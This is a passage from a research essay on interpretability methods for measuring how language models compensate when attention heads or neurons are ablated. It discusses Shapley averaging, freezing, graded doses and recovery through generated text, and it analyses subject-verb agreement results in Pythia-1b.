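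Another option is to average over the states in which a unit might be removed. Gong and colleagues mention Neuron Shapley, which is based on a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff. It averages the extra loss from removing a given unit over every order in which the units could be removed. For max(a, b), removing one unit adds 0 to the loss and then removing the other adds 10, so each unit averages 5. In the example of opposition, removing the first unit adds 6 if its opponent is still present and 10 if the opponent is already gone, for an average of 8. The opponent's average is −2.

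Shapley values add up to the full effect of ablating all the units, which makes them convenient for studying groups. But 20 units already have over a million subsets, so researchers have to sample them. Many subsets also leave the model badly damaged, so the average for a language model would include many effects measured on garbled text.

Researchers can also freeze later units at the values they had before the ablation, which prevents them from compensating. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight known backups, and the preference for the correct name fell by another 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups had been compensating. However, freezing also stops later units from responding in ordinary ways. If researchers freeze every unit after a head that carries grammatical number, the neurons that turn the number into a verb ending will behave as if the head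 were still intact. Freezing an opponent keeps its −4 in place after the 10 is removed, a combination that never occurs in the intact model. Freezing, like restoring units, works best on text written in advance.

Graded doses show whether compensation grows steadily or starts suddenly. They suit tests of number agreement, where each singular sentence has an obvious plural partner. They are less well suited to meaning, because a story about bees, for example, has no single opposite. Ahmad and colleagues note that with more than two alternatives, the same change can be a different dose for each later unit. A group of units also has no single dose, because one replacement method can put each unit at a different point on the scale.

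### Recovery through the text

A model that writes freely can also compensate through its own output, which becomes part of its input. Suppose an ablation weakens the units that carry the topic, but the model still writes "honey" in its first sentence. Every later token can then draw on that word, so the story may stay on topic although the damage is unchanged. Earlier text helps less with agreement, since the model has to match each new verb to its own subject. Free text could therefore make a loss of meaning harder to detect than a loss of grammar. This is a conjecture, and early errors can also make the rest of the text worse.

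*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) examines how models recover from corrupted input. It checks whether the recovery depends on particular heads by making 4, 6 or all 8 heads in a layer attend equally to every token so far. Researchers could test for compensation by making the same change while a lesioned model continues its own text. If the topic then disappeared much faster than in an intact model with the same change, the lesioned model had probably been relying on those heads to recover the topic from the text so far. Scoring predictions on fixed text avoids the problem but does not show what the model would write.

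### What is known about agreement

No study seems to have measured compensation directly in a grammatical task. The closest evidence comes from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), which traced subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b. After "The key to the cabinet", for example, the model should give "is" a higher probability than "are". The study measured this difference as the log ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over 192 sentence pairs.

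| Change to the model | One head | Head and 18 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| Mean ablation | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| Values from the opposite-number sentence | −1.25 | −2.29 |

A single head in layer 13 accounts for about two thirds of the preference for the correct verb. Removing it together with 18 neurons leaves a preference of 0.76, which makes the correct verb about twice as probable as the wrong one. Some of this remaining preference comes from other components that already carry grammatical number in the intact model, including a weaker head in layer 15. Yao and colleagues do not report how much that head contributed before and after the ablation, so the 0.76 alone does not show how much the remaining units compensated.

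The results can be used to check indirectly for a backup that switches on only when the number signal disappears. On the dose scale, mean ablation is close to 0 and swapping in the opposite value is −1. If the model's response were linear, the result of mean ablation would lie halfway between the intact and swapped results. A strong backup would keep the preference well above that halfway point. For the single head, the halfway point is 1.12 and the measured value is 1.15. For the head and neurons together, the halfway point is 0.60 and the measured value is 0.76, which is slightly more consistent with such a backup.

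This check would miss units that already oppose the signal before ablation, because their opposition changes in proportion to the signal. Pythia-1b may well have such units, since Yao and colleagues found late neurons that seem to lower the correct verb's score. To measure the compensation, researchers would have to record what these neurons and the layer-15 head add to the verb's score before and after ablating the layer-13 head. They would then need to repeat the measurement in the same model for a choice that depends on meaning.
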